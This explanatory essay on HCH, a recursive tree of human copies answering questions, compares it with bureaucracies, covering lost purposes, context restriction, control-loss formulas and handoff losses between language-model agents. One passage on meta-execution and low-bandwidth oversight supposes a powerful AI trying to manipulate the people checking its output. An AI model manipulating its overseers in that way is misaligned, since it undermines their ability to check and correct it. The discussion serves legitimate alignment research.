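# Bureaucratic failures and lost purposes in HCH, a hierarchy of human copies answering questions

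## What is HCH, and why compare it with a bureaucracy?

HCH is a thought experiment from AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. In it, a person answers a question with the help of copies of themselves, and each copy can consult further copies in the same way. HCH stands for "Humans Consulting HCH", a name that is recursive like the procedure. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano first posted the idea online in January 2016, and it appears on the forum LessWrong as *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018).

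Christiano wanted a precise way to specify "a human's enlightened judgment", or roughly what a person would conclude about a question with far more time and care than anyone has. If HCH captures that, AI developers have a definite training target. But HCH also resembles a huge bureaucracy in which copies of one person hold every job. In real bureaucracies, people often lose sight of what their work is for, and reports become more optimistic as they pass up the hierarchy. Alignment researchers disagree about whether HCH would have the same problems.

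### One question, many copies

The definition of HCH starts with a man, Hugh, and a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. So when Hugh consults the machine, he is in effect consulting a copy of himself, who also has the machine and can use it to consult another copy.

Hugh reads the question and answers it if he can. If it is too hard, he writes smaller questions whose answers would help and gives each to a separate copy of himself. Each copy likewise answers its question or divides it again. A copy that divides its question combines the answers it gets back and reports to whoever asked it, until the original Hugh has the answers he needs. A copy working on one question is a *node*. The copy that asked the question is its *parent*, and any copy it asks is its *child*.

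A LessWrong user, Vaniver, gave a mathematical example in the comments on Christiano's post. Hugh wants to prove a conjecture and sees that it would follow from lemmas A, B and C. The copy who receives A sees that it would follow from three smaller lemmas, and the copy who receives the first of those finds a proof. A copy can also report that it made no progress. Vaniver also noted that effort could be wasted, because copies in different branches rarely communicate and might prove the same lemma thousands of times.

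The recursion has to stop somewhere. If Hugh forwards every question unchanged, the result is an infinite chain of Hughs in which nobody does any work. Another commenter, cousin_it, pointed out that several things might satisfy HCH's recursive definition. For example, every copy might return a "universal answer", a text that persuades whoever reads it to return the same text, because the copies below it returned that answer. Christiano agreed that when the chain of questions never ends, specifying the person does not uniquely determine HCH, and that somebody would have to rule out the bad solutions. A tree with a set number of levels avoids this ambiguity because the copies at the bottom have no one to ask.

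Christiano's definition sets no time limit, but later discussions nearly always add one. The limit matters because a copy with unlimited time could ignore the machine and think for a million years. Rafael Harth, also in the comments, treats HCH as a family of schemes with two settings, the person *h* and the time *t* that each copy has. Ought, an organisation that ran experiments on dividing up cognitive work, uses fifteen minutes in its *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*. There, a procedure solves a task with at most *n* calls to a fifteen-minute worker, and HCH is the limiting case in which *n* has no bound. A copy's clock has to stop while its children work. Otherwise the whole tree would have to finish within the top person's fifteen minutes, and the copies would add very little.

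### Weak and strong HCH

The 2016 definition is now called *weak* HCH. Each copy answers one question and then ceases to exist. In *strong* HCH, a later extension by Christiano, a parent can ask a child follow-up questions, and messages can contain *pointers*, which are labels that stand for a piece of data or another copy. The recipient can open a pointer or pass it on unopened.

Ought uses the task of sorting a list of a million items to show why pointers matter. No copy could read the list in fifteen minutes, so without pointers no copy could receive the task. With them, a copy can send sections of the list to its children without looking at most of it. Follow-up questions go to saved versions of a copy. Each message brings back a reply and a pointer to a new version that remembers the exchange, while the older version stays available for a different question.

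Pointers to copies also let a child ask its parent questions. Suppose a child has to report a length and does not know which unit would be useful. If the message included a pointer to the parent, the child can ask, but in weak HCH it has to guess. Much of the argument about lost purposes depends on this difference, which the name "HCH" obscures. According to Alex Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018), most people who write "HCH" mean the weak version, whereas Christiano came to mean the strong one.

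### How training would approximate it

Nobody can build an unlimited tree of copied people, but HCH serves as an ideal for a training method called *iterated amplification*. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method for tasks too complicated for a person to demonstrate or judge directly. In its simplest form, developers first train a model to imitate a person answering questions, then give the person many copies of that model as assistants. The person with assistants is slower than the model but can answer harder questions by dividing them. Developers train a second model to imitate the person with assistants, give the person copies of the second model, and repeat. If every imitation were perfect, the first model would match a person alone, the second a tree of two levels, the third a tree of three, and the sequence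 would approach HCH. The training signal for a hard problem comes from solutions to easier ones, with no outside reward. Christiano and colleagues found that the method could efficiently learn complex behaviour in algorithmic environments, where problems are much more clearly defined than questions about where to live.

Real imitations would be imperfect, and a trained model might work nothing like a committee on the inside. Zhu warns that people often misread the relation between the model and HCH. The resemblance is closest during amplification, when copies of the model divide up a task, but the model produced by training can reach its answers in some other way. The training also doesn't have to be imitation. Christiano distinguished a system that predicts what the person would say after consulting it from one he called max-HCH, which produces whatever the person, after consulting it, would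 rate most highly. A copy of Hugh tries to answer Hugh's question, while a max-HCH system tries to get a high rating from Hugh, and the answer he rates most highly may not be the one that best answers his question.

In the original post, Christiano hoped that such a system would, at best, be as capable as the learning algorithm underneath it and still reflect the person's considered judgment. He was unsure of both, and saw a tension between them because a more guarded person gives up capability for safety. HCH could therefore return nothing useful, or it could return a competent answer to something other than what the person cared about. The comparison with bureaucracy applies to both failures, though the second is more worrying for alignment.

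### How big is the tree?

Let each node ask *b* subquestions, and let the tree have *d* levels, counting the person at the top as the first. The number of nodes is then

1 + *b* + *b*² + … + *b*^(*d*−1) = (*b*^*d* − 1) / (*b* − 1).

In the comments on *Humans Consulting HCH*, cousin_it asked what the hardest problem would be that HCH could solve with ten levels, ten queries per person and one day of thinking each. The formula gives 1,111,111,111 nodes, which amounts to about three million years of labour. A billion of those nodes, or 90 per cent, are on the bottom level, where each person has one day and no help. The question must stay intact through nine handovers to reach them, and anything they find must pass through nine more to reach the top.

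Christiano replied that the answer depended on the person, but that this setup was roughly at the level of "go from no calculus to general relativity", at least if the copies could use pointers. He added that it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. Someone objected that a day is too short to become fluent even in calculus. Cousin_it asked Christiano to describe a typical day for people at various levels of the tree, but the thread contains no answer.

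This claim is striking because no copy has time to finish the textbook, so the tree would somehow have to use calculus that none of its members knew. Zhu discusses how people ignorant of calculus might design a rocket, and suggests that strong HCH could keep the accumulated knowledge in a shared external memory, with the copies working on it like ants in a colony. He admits he is unsure of the details. Christiano's figure is best read as a measure of his optimism, since nobody has derived it from anything.

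HCH can supply enough total thinking time. Zhu guesses that a person of IQ 120 who knew only arithmetic could prove Fermat's last theorem in two billion years of reflection, and an HCH tree with thirteen levels instead of ten would supply three billion. But this comparison assumes that one mind's continuous thought is interchangeable with the same amount of time cut into single days, which is in doubt.

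### The house-buyer

In the comments under Ajeya Cotra's *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, asked why anyone would expect HCH to bring the same benefits as one person thinking for a long time. Cotra answered with a more everyday example, choosing where to buy a house. There are hundreds of cities to consider, dozens of neighbourhoods in each, and dozens of things to check about each neighbourhood, such as safety, walkability and price per square foot. With enough time, a buyer would go through them all. A buyer with many copies can instead assign one to each feature of each neighbourhood. These copies report to another copy, which judges the neighbourhood as a whole. The neighbourhoods are then compared in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, and the winner is reported to the buyer.

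As an invented example, the buyer might consider 200 cities with 30 neighbourhoods each, or 6,000 neighbourhoods. Checking 30 features of each neighbourhood would take 180,000 copies, one per feature. Another 6,000 copies would judge the neighbourhoods and 5,999 would compare them in pairs, for a staff of about 192,000. At fifteen minutes each, they would work 48,000 hours, which would take one person about 24 years full-time. Because the copies do not travel, they would need to look things up. Ought thinks the scheme can accommodate this as long as the facts change slowly compared with the time the tree takes.

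Suppose the buyer wants a child to be able to walk to school, but formed this wish only that morning, while thinking about the question. Every copy starts with the buyer's memories from before the question arrived, so none of them starts out knowing about the wish. The copy who scores a neighbourhood's walkability learns of it only if somebody includes it in the message.

Wentworth replied to Cotra that the example assumes problems factor, meaning they can be split into pieces that people can solve separately. Cotra accepted this, at least for the question that matters most in an alignment scheme, which is how good an AI's proposed action is. House-hunting looks like a favourable case, since the lists of neighbourhoods and features exist before anyone starts work.

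### The office with one employee

Both defenders and critics of HCH have compared it with organisations. Zhu argues that even weak HCH is powerful because it can do the intellectual work of a corporation. One copy can make some progress and hand its notes to the next, so a chain of copies can emulate one person thinking for a long time. A tree can then emulate a team of such people, a team of teams, and eventually the intellectual work of any corporation or economy. In the thread under Cotra's post, Wentworth objected that HCH is "more like an infinite bureaucracy" than like a person thinking for a long time. A person has underlings who each think briefly and have underlings of their own. Nobody in the structure thinks for long, even though the total thinking time may be vast.

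| | An ordinary office | HCH |
|---|---|---|
| Division of labour | Each employee takes part of a job | Each copy takes a subquestion |
| Levels | Managers assign work to subordinates | Parents put questions to children |
| Reports | Results travel up, usually in summary | Answers travel up, usually in summary |
| Staff | Many people with different aims and skills | One person throughout |
| Careers and wages | Both influence what people do and say | Neither exists |
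| Length of service | Often years | Minutes or a day; strong HCH allows follow-ups |
| Headcount | Limited by a budget | Unlimited in the ideal |
| Contact | Meetings, corridor talk, shared files, messages | Messages only; strong HCH adds pointers |

The first three rows are what make HCH a bureaucracy. The remaining rows include disadvantages as well as advantages. A copy that lives for fifteen minutes has no promotion to seek, but it also lacks the experience of an office clerk who, after ten years in the job, often knows what a form is for without being told. Having one person in every post removes rivalry between departments, but also removes the colleague who would have seen the problem differently. Unlimited staff can check everything twice, but only if someone knows what to check.

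Wentworth thinks HCH would fail in much the same ways as real bureaucracies, and for the same underlying reasons. He attributes these failures more to the difficulty of dividing problems and passing on information than to selfish staff. Others think HCH differs from bureaucracies in ways that remove the main causes of failure. Joe Collman stresses that the copies share their unselfish values and can spend nearly all their effort on catching errors. Wei Dai argues that economists' explanations of inefficient organisations depend on people wanting different things.

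## How does a purpose get lost when a question is divided?

Decades before anyone proposed HCH, sociologists were studying *goal displacement*, in which people in an organisation come to pursue a means, such as a rule or a subgoal, instead of the purpose behind it. Some of the causes they found depend on careers and loyalties, which copies of Hugh do not have, but others require only limited attention and missing information, which affect Hugh as much as anyone.

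### Attachment to rules

The best-known account of goal displacement is an essay that the sociologist Robert Merton published in 1940 and reprinted in *Social Theory and Social Structure* (1957). A bureaucracy needs its officials to behave predictably, so it teaches them more devotion to the rules than the work requires, much as an engineer designs a bridge to hold more than the expected load. Officials then grow attached to the rules themselves and apply them to cases the rule-makers did not foresee, even if that defeats the rules' purpose.

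One of his examples is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian who piloted Admiral Byrd's flight over the South Pole. Balchen wanted American citizenship, which required five years of continuous residence. Officials ruled that his trip to Antarctica had interrupted his residence, although he went on a ship flying the American flag, as a member of an American expedition, to a region known as Little America.

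Merton traces this attachment to the official's working life. Promotion by seniority, rising salaries and pensions reward caution. Colleagues who share a career defend each other and take pride in established methods. Almost none of this applies to HCH, where nobody has a career or enough time to become attached to a procedure. But if designers spent months training Hugh in one method of dividing questions, every copy would start with that method and might use it where it didn't fit. Merton, borrowing from the economist Thorstein Veblen, calls this "trained incapacity", in which a skill that worked in the past becomes a blind spot when conditions change.

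One step in the argument doesn't depend on anyone having a career. People write rules before they see the cases, and a parent in HCH likewise writes a subquestion before knowing what the child will find. A reader can recognise an exception if they know what the instruction is for, but will probably miss it otherwise. The officials in Balchen's case may well have understood the residence rule. They said that they could not treat Little America as American soil without trespassing on international questions, so they lacked the authority to make an exception. A copy of Hugh, by contrast, is free to reply that the question seems to be the wrong one, but it may not know enough to say so.

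In *The Bureaucratic System of Organization*, the French sociologist Michel Crozier asks a question that Merton's account leaves unanswered, which is why bureaucracies don't keep getting worse. If rigid behaviour causes trouble with the public, and that trouble leads managers to tighten control, officials should become more rigid every year. This spiral cannot start within a single HCH tree, because no copy lasts long enough to tighten control. It could start among the designers if they responded to every bad answer by giving Hugh more instructions.

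### Narrow attention

Philip Selznick, another American sociologist, traced the trouble to delegation itself, which he called a precarious venture. A manager who hands over a task depends on people who have concerns of their own. *The Concept of Organization* quotes his phrase for this, the "recalcitrance of the tools of action". His 1949 study of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a New Deal agency, described how specialists grow narrower and more protective of their own group, which creates problems that seem to call for still more specialists. According to Crozier, Selznick also saw that the agency kept this in check by giving outside interests and its own experts a share in decisions, and by spreading a common ideology among staff at every level. HCH has an extreme form of common ideology, since all its staff have one person's beliefs and values.

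Selznick had another explanation, which does not depend on rivalry. In a passage reproduced on the quotation site Quotewise, he observes that running an organisation creates problems unrelated to its professed goals. As these problems take up more of people's time and thought, they replace the professed goals in practice. In an office this might take years, but a copy of Hugh is in this position from the start, because it sees only its subquestion and spends its whole working life on it.

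James March and Herbert Simon, in their 1958 book *Organizations*, went further towards an explanation based on attention alone. Nobody can keep a whole complex problem in mind, so organisations split it into parts. Each unit leaves the other parts out of its picture of the situation and judges its decisions by its own subgoal. *Attention and Organizations*, by Jonaityte and Warglien, describes the tradition that grew from this work, in which organisations are a response to the limits of human attention and the design of a task directs what people notice. This narrowness is a side effect of dividing a large problem to make it manageable, which is also why HCH divides problems.

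The classic evidence is an experiment that Simon published with DeWitt Dearborn, also in 1958. They gave 23 executives from one company the same business case and asked each for the most important problem in it. Five of the six sales executives named sales, compared with five of the other seventeen. *Selectivity and selective perception*, a later study that used fuller measures of managers' work histories and beliefs, did not find their perception so narrow. Beyer, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (1997), in *The selective perception of managers revisited*, traced the disagreement to differences in procedure, finding that managers noticed a broader range of problems when the experimenters encouraged them to name more.

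These results are only partly relevant to HCH, because the executives had spent years in their departments and a copy of Hugh has spent no time in one. The 1997 finding is more useful, because it suggests that a parent can get a broader answer just by asking for one, although the parent then has more to read.

### Plans that other people made

*Lost Purposes* (Yudkowsky, 2007) combines the two groups of causes. Someone who drives to a supermarket for chocolate must first open the car door, but if the supermarket has no chocolate, the driver doesn't keep opening and slamming the door. One mind can keep track of how the value of each step depends on later steps, and Yudkowsky says he rarely sees people lose track of plans they devised themselves. A large organisation may pay someone for every door opened, because doors are easy to count, and that person need not care whether anyone eats chocolate.

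With each link between an action and its consequence, he writes, "information is lost, incentive is lost". His account of American schools includes both losses. Incentive is lost because politicians want to look busy before the next election. Information is lost because textbook committees for different grades do not coordinate, so publishers cram every subject into every book and teachers get through less than a quarter of it. Replacing everyone with copies of one devoted teacher would remove the desire to impress voters. But two copies choosing books for different grades could still buy overlapping ones if they had no contact with each other.

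Yudkowsky also gives an example that doesn't involve an organisation. The swordsman Miyamoto Musashi warned that a fighter who thinks only of parrying or striking will fail to cut the enemy. Yudkowsky suggests that fighters may forget this aim, even when their lives are at stake, if they learned the moves from someone else. They know when to parry but not why, so they do not notice exceptions to the usual rule.

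Whether HCH loses purposes depends a good deal on whether it is more like the driver or the pupil. No single copy ever holds the whole plan, though HCH's defenders can say that Hugh made all of it himself, like the driver. A child copy is like the pupil in that it receives a step that another copy worked out after their memories diverged. Because the two copies think exactly alike, the child should find the missing reasons easier to guess, but it still isn't given them.

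### The walk to school

A purpose can disappear even when nobody is careless. The house-buyer, for example, decided this morning that a child should be able to walk to school. Suppose one of the 6,000 neighbourhoods is called Eastfield.

The buyer's purpose includes the walk to school and many other wishes. The buyer writes a question to stand in for it: "Would Eastfield be a good place for us to live?" The copy who reads the question doesn't know about this morning's decision, but the question seems adequate because the copy knows the family, its budget and its tastes.

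The copy responsible for Eastfield lists what a sensible buyer would check, and asks a child, "How safe is this area?" The word "safe" now has to convey everything the copy meant by it. *Ends and Means in Planning* points out that planners often have to reduce a vague end to something specific before they can use it to choose. The child reduces "safe" to the burglary rate, because it has fifteen minutes, the police publish the figures, and burglary is a reasonable thing for a house buyer to look up. Eastfield's rate is half the city average. While checking a map, the child also sees a four-lane road through the middle of the neighbourhood.

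The copy reports that Eastfield is safe, with half the usual rate of burglary. It leaves out the road, which has no obvious bearing on the security of a house. The copy above it compiles thirty such reports into a paragraph and writes "very safe", without mentioning burglary. March and Simon called this *uncertainty absorption*, in which people draw a conclusion from evidence and pass on only the conclusion. Eastfield then ranks above the places it is compared with, and the buyer reads that it is safe, affordable and has good schools.

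The buyer cannot tell from this that anything is missing, because a report on a neighbourhood with no dangerous roads would look the same. To notice the omission, the buyer would have to ask what "safe" meant two levels down, and they have no particular reason to ask after a favourable answer. Ought similarly describes the general danger as one where every worker does their best with what they can see and nobody makes an obvious local mistake, but the whole fails because no one sees the big picture.

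Shared values do prevent a cruder failure. *Ends and Means in Planning* distinguishes the *active* elements of an end, which a planner sets out to achieve, from the *contextual* ones, which the planner isn't seeking but would be sorry to lose. A man who burns down his house to get rid of the rats in the cellar has ignored a contextual end. No copy of the buyer would recommend this, because every copy already knows that the buyer wants to keep the house. But the copies miss ends that are new or particular to this decision and that the buyer hasn't mentioned.

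Mentioning the walk to school would have taken about ten words, but it was hard to know that the walk mattered. The buyer has hundreds of wishes and circumstances that could affect the choice, and which ones matter depends on facts about Eastfield that the buyer is asking other copies to find.

### Why designers leave context out

Designers of these schemes have often deliberately limited the context each copy receives, even though giving every copy the full context is the obvious remedy if missing context causes the trouble.

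The simplest reason is that a copy with fifteen minutes cannot read a long file and also do some work. Another is that iterated amplification trains a model to answer questions as the person would, and short, self-contained questions are easier to learn than ones that depend on pages of background. Ought also wants to put a fixed limit on how much a worker can see, so that the worker could face only a finite number of situations. Restricted questions also save work, because if a worker answers without seeing some piece of information, the system can store the answer and reuse it whatever that information turns out to be. For example, one answer to "How safe is Eastfield?" can serve every buyer who asks, while an answer about one child's route to school is useful to almost nobody else.

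The remaining reason is security, since a long message might contain something that makes the reader go wrong, such as a manipulative argument. Christiano proposed a technique called *meta-execution*, which hides a worker's task behind pointers and has a tree of other workers decide what that worker should do. In Ought's illustration, a worker might see only that a question starts with one hidden word and continues with others. Opening the pointer to a word shows that it starts with some letter and continues with more letters. The workers can examine a harmful text piece by piece, without any of them reading enough to be influenced by it.

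In 2018, the alignment researcher William Saunders drew the same contrast between *high-bandwidth* oversight, where the person supervising a model reads a substantial amount at once, and *low-bandwidth* oversight, where the person sees very little. If the possible messages are few and short enough, developers have some hope of checking that the person responds safely to all of them, which nobody could do for every possible fifteen-minute document.

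Restricting what each copy sees leaves most of the person's understanding unused. Suppose an estate agent has written a persuasive and misleading brochure about Eastfield. A copy who sees one number from it at a time is hard to mislead, but will never look at a map, remember what it is like to cross a main road with an eight-year-old, and decide to mention the road. People are good at noticing relevant things that nobody told them to look for, but they need a fairly wide view of the situation to do so. Restricting context therefore protects the tree against hostile messages but makes it more prone to failures that nobody intends. Which danger is greater depends on the question. House-hunting involves few texts that could corrupt a sensible adult, so a buyer should probably accept the wider view. The case for restriction is stronger when the material comes from a powerful AI system that might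 be trying to influence the reader.

### Sending the reason along

Wentworth argues that giving every copy a written account of what the buyer wants would still not be enough, because a problem put into English is already a proxy for the real problem. His example from his own research is that it is easy to decide a theory needs a definition of "knowledge" and then produce one that fits the word but not the idea that prompted the search. Software engineers may also build the wrong thing even after a manager has explained the entire project in reasonable detail, without dividing it. More careful instructions cannot solve this either. Wentworth compares managers to legislators, who cannot write laws that settle every odd case in advance and must leave many judgements to the courts.

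Collman replies that the top copy need not divide a complex question. It can forward the original wording to many teams of copies, who try different approaches and criticise each other's work. This at least removes one source of loss, since a single poor division at the top would otherwise damage everything below it. In strong HCH, a child could also ask its parent what an ambiguous phrase meant.

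Wentworth's comparison with software companies is too pessimistic in one respect. An engineer and a manager may use a word differently, but if Hugh has had a certain idea of "knowledge" for years, his copy will understand the word in the same way. Wentworth's objection still applies fully to whatever Hugh has worked out since the copies' memories diverged. That may be very little for an easy question, but it could be most of what matters for a hard one, because people tend to discover what they are really asking while trying to answer it. The teams that receive the original question will also have to divide it eventually, since no copy can solve it in fifteen minutes, and each division depends on new thinking that the next level hasn't done.

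To keep the whole purpose intact, then, a message has to include the original question, the reason for it, and the reason for every subquestion on the way down, so messages get longer as the tree gets deeper. Suppose the original question and its background take 500 words, each level adds 100 words for its own question and the reason for it, and a copy reads 250 words a minute.

| Level of the tree | Words to read | Reading time | Share of fifteen minutes |
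|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 600 | 2.4 minutes | 16% |
| 5 | 900 | 3.6 minutes | 24% |
| 10 | 1,400 | 5.6 minutes | 37% |
| 20 | 2,400 | 9.6 minutes | 64% |
| 34 | 3,800 | 15.2 minutes | 101% |

The time this takes rises steadily with depth, so it is manageable in a shallow tree. In cousin_it's ten-level tree, however, each of the billion copies on the bottom level would spend more than a third of its fifteen minutes learning the purpose of its work. A copy on the 34th level would run out of time before it finished reading its instructions. These figures exclude the time needed to work out which of the wishes in the file bear on the question. The file also undoes the other benefits of restriction. Questions become too specific for anyone to reuse the answers, and a harmful passage in the original text reaches every copy in the tree.

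Sending the file as a pointer would save time, because the copy receiving it could leave it unopened. But the copy that looked up burglary figures had no reason to think it had misunderstood the question, so it might well not have opened the file. The other way to save time is for each copy to shorten the file before passing it on. Messages then stay the same length at any depth, but a copy on the tenth level learns the buyer's purpose from a summary that other copies have rewritten up to eight times.

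## How much of an intention survives many levels?

A summary that eight copies have rewritten in turn might keep most of the buyer's purpose or hardly any of it. The economist Oliver Williamson proposed a formula for this kind of loss in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967) to explain why firms stop growing. The formula applies to employees who want exactly what their superiors want, so it should also apply to copies of Hugh.

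### The owl that became a cat

Williamson's evidence came from the British psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who published experiments in 1920 and 1932 in which people passed descriptions, arguments and drawings down a line, each reproducing the previous person's version. Names and numbers seldom survived more than a few retellings, and adjectives and opinions turned into their opposites. In one series, eighteen people redrew an owl in turn, and it ended up as a recognisable cat. People were often quite satisfied with their versions and thought they had left out only minor details. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) presents Williamson's account at length and adds that Roediger and colleagues found the same pattern in 2014 in virtually every experiment of this type.

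Williamson argued that each new level of management causes information to be lost in two ways. Information is retold once more between the workers and the top executive. The top executive also has more to keep track of and, if already busy, can take in the new material only by accepting less detail about the old. Instructions going down lose detail for the same reason. Williamson called the combined effect control loss, and wrote that it occurs even if subordinates' objectives are "perfectly consonant with those of their superiors", though conflicting objectives make it worse.

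Both losses apply to HCH, where the top copy has fifteen minutes however large the tree grows. But messages in HCH should decay more slowly than Bartlett's owl drawing did. His subjects differed from one another and relied on memory, while a copy of Hugh shares its parent's associations and can quote the parent's exact words.

### Williamson's formula

Suppose a subordinate satisfies a fraction *a* of a superior's intentions, where *a* lies between 0 and 1. This is the compliance parameter, and it covers everything that goes wrong at one link, in instructions and reports alike. Each superior has *s* subordinates, and the firm has *n* levels. The bottom level then has *s*^(*n*−1) workers, with *n* − 1 links between them and the top, so the share of the top's intention that reaches the work is *a*^(*n*−1). Useful output is the number of workers multiplied by that share:

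*s*^(*n*−1) × *a*^(*n*−1) = (*as*)^(*n*−1).

| Levels | Links | *a* = 0.9 | *a* = 0.95 | *a* = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 81% | 90% | 98% |
| 5 | 4 | 66% | 81% | 96% |
| 10 | 9 | 39% | 63% | 91% |
| 20 | 19 | 14% | 38% | 83% |

A gap of nine percentage points at one link grows to more than fifty over ten levels. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to AI agents. It assumes that each handover loses 3 per cent of the intent, so a chain of five agents loses about 14 per cent of the original and a chain of ten loses about 26 per cent.

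None of this yet limits the size of a firm, because total output keeps growing with every level as long as *as* is greater than 1. The limit comes from wages. Let *P* be the value of a worker's full output after materials, *w* a worker's wage, and *β* the ratio of a manager's pay to that of the people one level below. The firm then earns

*P*(*as*)^(*n*−1) − *w*(*s*^(*n*−1) + *βs*^(*n*−2) + … + *β*^(*n*−1)).

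Each level multiplies the payroll by about *s* but multiplies useful output by only *as*, so costs eventually overtake income. According to the economist Dilip Mookherjee, in *Incentives in Hierarchies* (2009), the most profitable number of levels, *n**, is the one at which

*a*^(*n**−1) = (*w*/*P*) × *s*/(*s* − *β*) × log *s* / log(*as*).

In an invented example, a worker's full output is worth £100 a day and the wage is £50. Each manager has five subordinates and earns 50% more than they do, and *a* is 0.9. With three levels and 25 workers, the firm makes a profit of about £290 a day. Adding a fourth level brings it to 125 workers but reduces the profit to about £260, and adding a fifth produces a loss of about £3,500. If *a* were 0.99, both extra levels would raise the profit.

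Ideal HCH pays no wages, so this reason to stop growing disappears. With a value of 0.9, cousin_it's ten-level tree would waste 61 per cent of the work on the bottom level, but the rest would still amount to 387 million days spent on what the top copy wanted. Williamson's model alone therefore supports HCH's critics less than they might expect, because it shows that a deep hierarchy wastes effort, and the effort available to HCH is unlimited.

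### When every answer has to be right

In the model, workers' outputs add up. If a tenth of a shoe factory's workers misunderstand their orders, the factory can still sell everyone else's shoes. But HCH has to produce a single answer, which may depend on every sub-answer below it.

A tree in which each node asks two questions, with ten levels below the root, has 2¹¹ − 1 = 2,047 nodes. If each node is right 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, and the final answer is right only if every node is, the chance of a right final answer is 0.99^2047, or about one in a billion. Williamson's formula gives 90 per cent for the same depth and the same 1 per cent loss because it counts only the ten links on a single path, not every node in the tree. For the final answer to be right nine times in ten, each node could make a mistake only once in about 19,000 questions. In cousin_it's tree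 of 1.1 billion nodes, the limit would be one mistake in about ten billion questions.

Mathematical proofs have this structure. A proof of Hugh's conjecture that relies on lemmas A, B and C fails if any lemma is false or any step in proving a lemma is false. Long calculations are similar, as are computer programs in which any faulty part can crash the whole program.

Individual errors matter much less when choosing a house. A wrong burglary figure for a neighbourhood that was going to lose anyway changes nothing. In a knockout tournament of 6,000 neighbourhoods, the best one has to win at most thirteen comparisons, so if copies judge each comparison correctly 99 per cent of the time, it wins the tournament about 88 per cent of the time. When it loses, it probably loses to a place nearly as good. Individual failures can matter even less in a search. If a thousand copies look for a counterexample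 to a conjecture and each has a 1 per cent chance of finding one, the chance that at least one succeeds is above 99.99 per cent, provided the copies above can recognise a real counterexample.

*Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026), a mathematical study of trees of language-model agents, draws a similar contrast between these trees and electronic circuits. In a circuit built from unreliable parts, several inputs can carry the same signal and so correct one another, whereas agents in a tree usually have different subtasks, so another agent's work can't replace a missing piece. The paper also uses an all-or-nothing formula for errors that reach the top agent, but describes it as too harsh because a task can usually survive one wrong fact.

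One in a billion is likewise a worst case, because a parent may notice an absurd answer, and several copies can answer the same question and vote. The calculation also assumes that mistakes are independent, while copies of one person will tend to make the same ones. Shared mistakes make the proof more likely to succeed, because if all 2,047 nodes tended to fail on the same occasions, they would all be right together nearly 99 per cent of the time. But in the house search, if every copy takes "safe" to mean a low burglary rate, the error affects all 6,000 neighbourhoods, and comparing them will not expose it.

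### Economists' objections

Mookherjee points out that Williamson assumes a value for *a* and never explains what causes control loss. Calvo and Wellisz (1978), in *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm*, tried to explain it by shirking. In their model, as Mookherjee describes it, workers choose how much of the week to work and lose pay for any time a supervisor catches them idle. As the firm grows, an owner who supervises everyone alone has to check each worker less often, so people work less. The owner can hire supervisors, but they need supervising too. Calvo and Wellisz concluded that the number of levels may limit a firm's size if employees can tell when someone is monitoring them, but not if they can't.

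Economists disagree about whether this result holds. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn write that Camacho and White refuted it mathematically in 1981, and that only "brave additional assumptions" can save it. The dispute has little bearing on HCH, because surprise inspections work on people who would rather be doing something else. The copy that looked up Eastfield's burglary rate was already working as hard as it could, and would have looked up the same figure if supervised.

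In 1980, Marris and Mueller challenged the idea that errors compound. According to van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, Marris and Mueller argued that errors grow in proportion to the number of levels and that good monitoring can shrink an error as the message travels, which would let a firm grow forever without losing efficiency. Adding and compounding give similar totals when errors are small. Nine links that each lose 1 per cent lose 9 per cent in total if the losses add and 8.6 per cent if they compound.

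Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject the more important claim, the one about monitoring, because a copy of a message cannot be more faithful than the original. That is true, but a reader can still repair a damaged copy by asking the sender or, if they know the sender well enough, by guessing what the message should have said. Every copy of Hugh knows the sender extremely well, and in strong HCH it may also be able to ask.

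The same two researchers added time to Williamson's model by simulating one superior and one subordinate who exchanged orders and reports for 100 rounds. Both were honest, and the subordinate carried out each order exactly as he understood it. Noise slightly damaged every message, and when the superior had poor information she asked poor questions, which brought her still poorer information. Control collapsed suddenly in eight of ten runs, and in the other two when they ran for longer. The researchers concluded that every organisation eventually becomes uncontrollable.

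This conclusion depends heavily on the assumed relationship between the quality of requests and the quality of the subordinate's answers. In an earlier version, the two fell in proportion, and no collapse occurred. It appeared only after the researchers made answer quality proportional to request quality raised to the power of 1.2, reasoning that people distort a message more when it makes less sense to them. The experiments they cite support the direction of this change but not the number. Such a spiral also needs a long series of exchanges between the same two copies, which only strong HCH allows.

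Evidence from real firms is thinner. In *Bureaucratic Limits of Firm Size*, Canbäck (2003) tested a later and broader theory of Williamson's on 784 large American manufacturers, using the number of levels as a proxy for message distortion. The results fitted the theory: bureaucratic failures were associated with lower growth and profit. But counting levels cannot separate the effect of distorted messages from the other effects of a tall hierarchy. Canbäck also notes that no American business at the time had more than ten levels or a million employees. Cousin_it's tree also has ten levels, but over a thousand times as many staff.

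### Some messages travel better than others

Using a single value of *a* for every message is a simplification. In the 1970s the management scholar William Ouchi analysed 2,363 questionnaires from 215 departments to compare how superiors at successive levels controlled the people below them. Control by results passed through three levels with relatively little loss. Control of behaviour, where a superior directs how people do the work, showed almost no consistency from one level to the next. Ouchi attributed this to local conditions. In another study, of 78 department-store companies, he found that larger companies relied more on measured results.

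Ouchi studied styles of supervision, not the wording of orders, so his data give no value for *a*. They do suggest that a request for a figure will survive being passed down a hierarchy better than a request to look at a neighbourhood as the buyer would. This only partly helps HCH, because the copy that was asked for a figure, the burglary rate, supplied it and left out the road.

Researchers have begun to measure what is lost in a single handoff between language-model agents, the most likely stand-ins for copies of Hugh in practice. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) examined cases where an orchestrator, the agent that assigns the work, had to tell a coding subagent which field names a program must use. In 29 of 292 builds, or 9.9 per cent, the orchestrator had a name that the subagent needed but never passed it on. The count is a minimum because it excludes names that the subagent received only after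 it had written the code.

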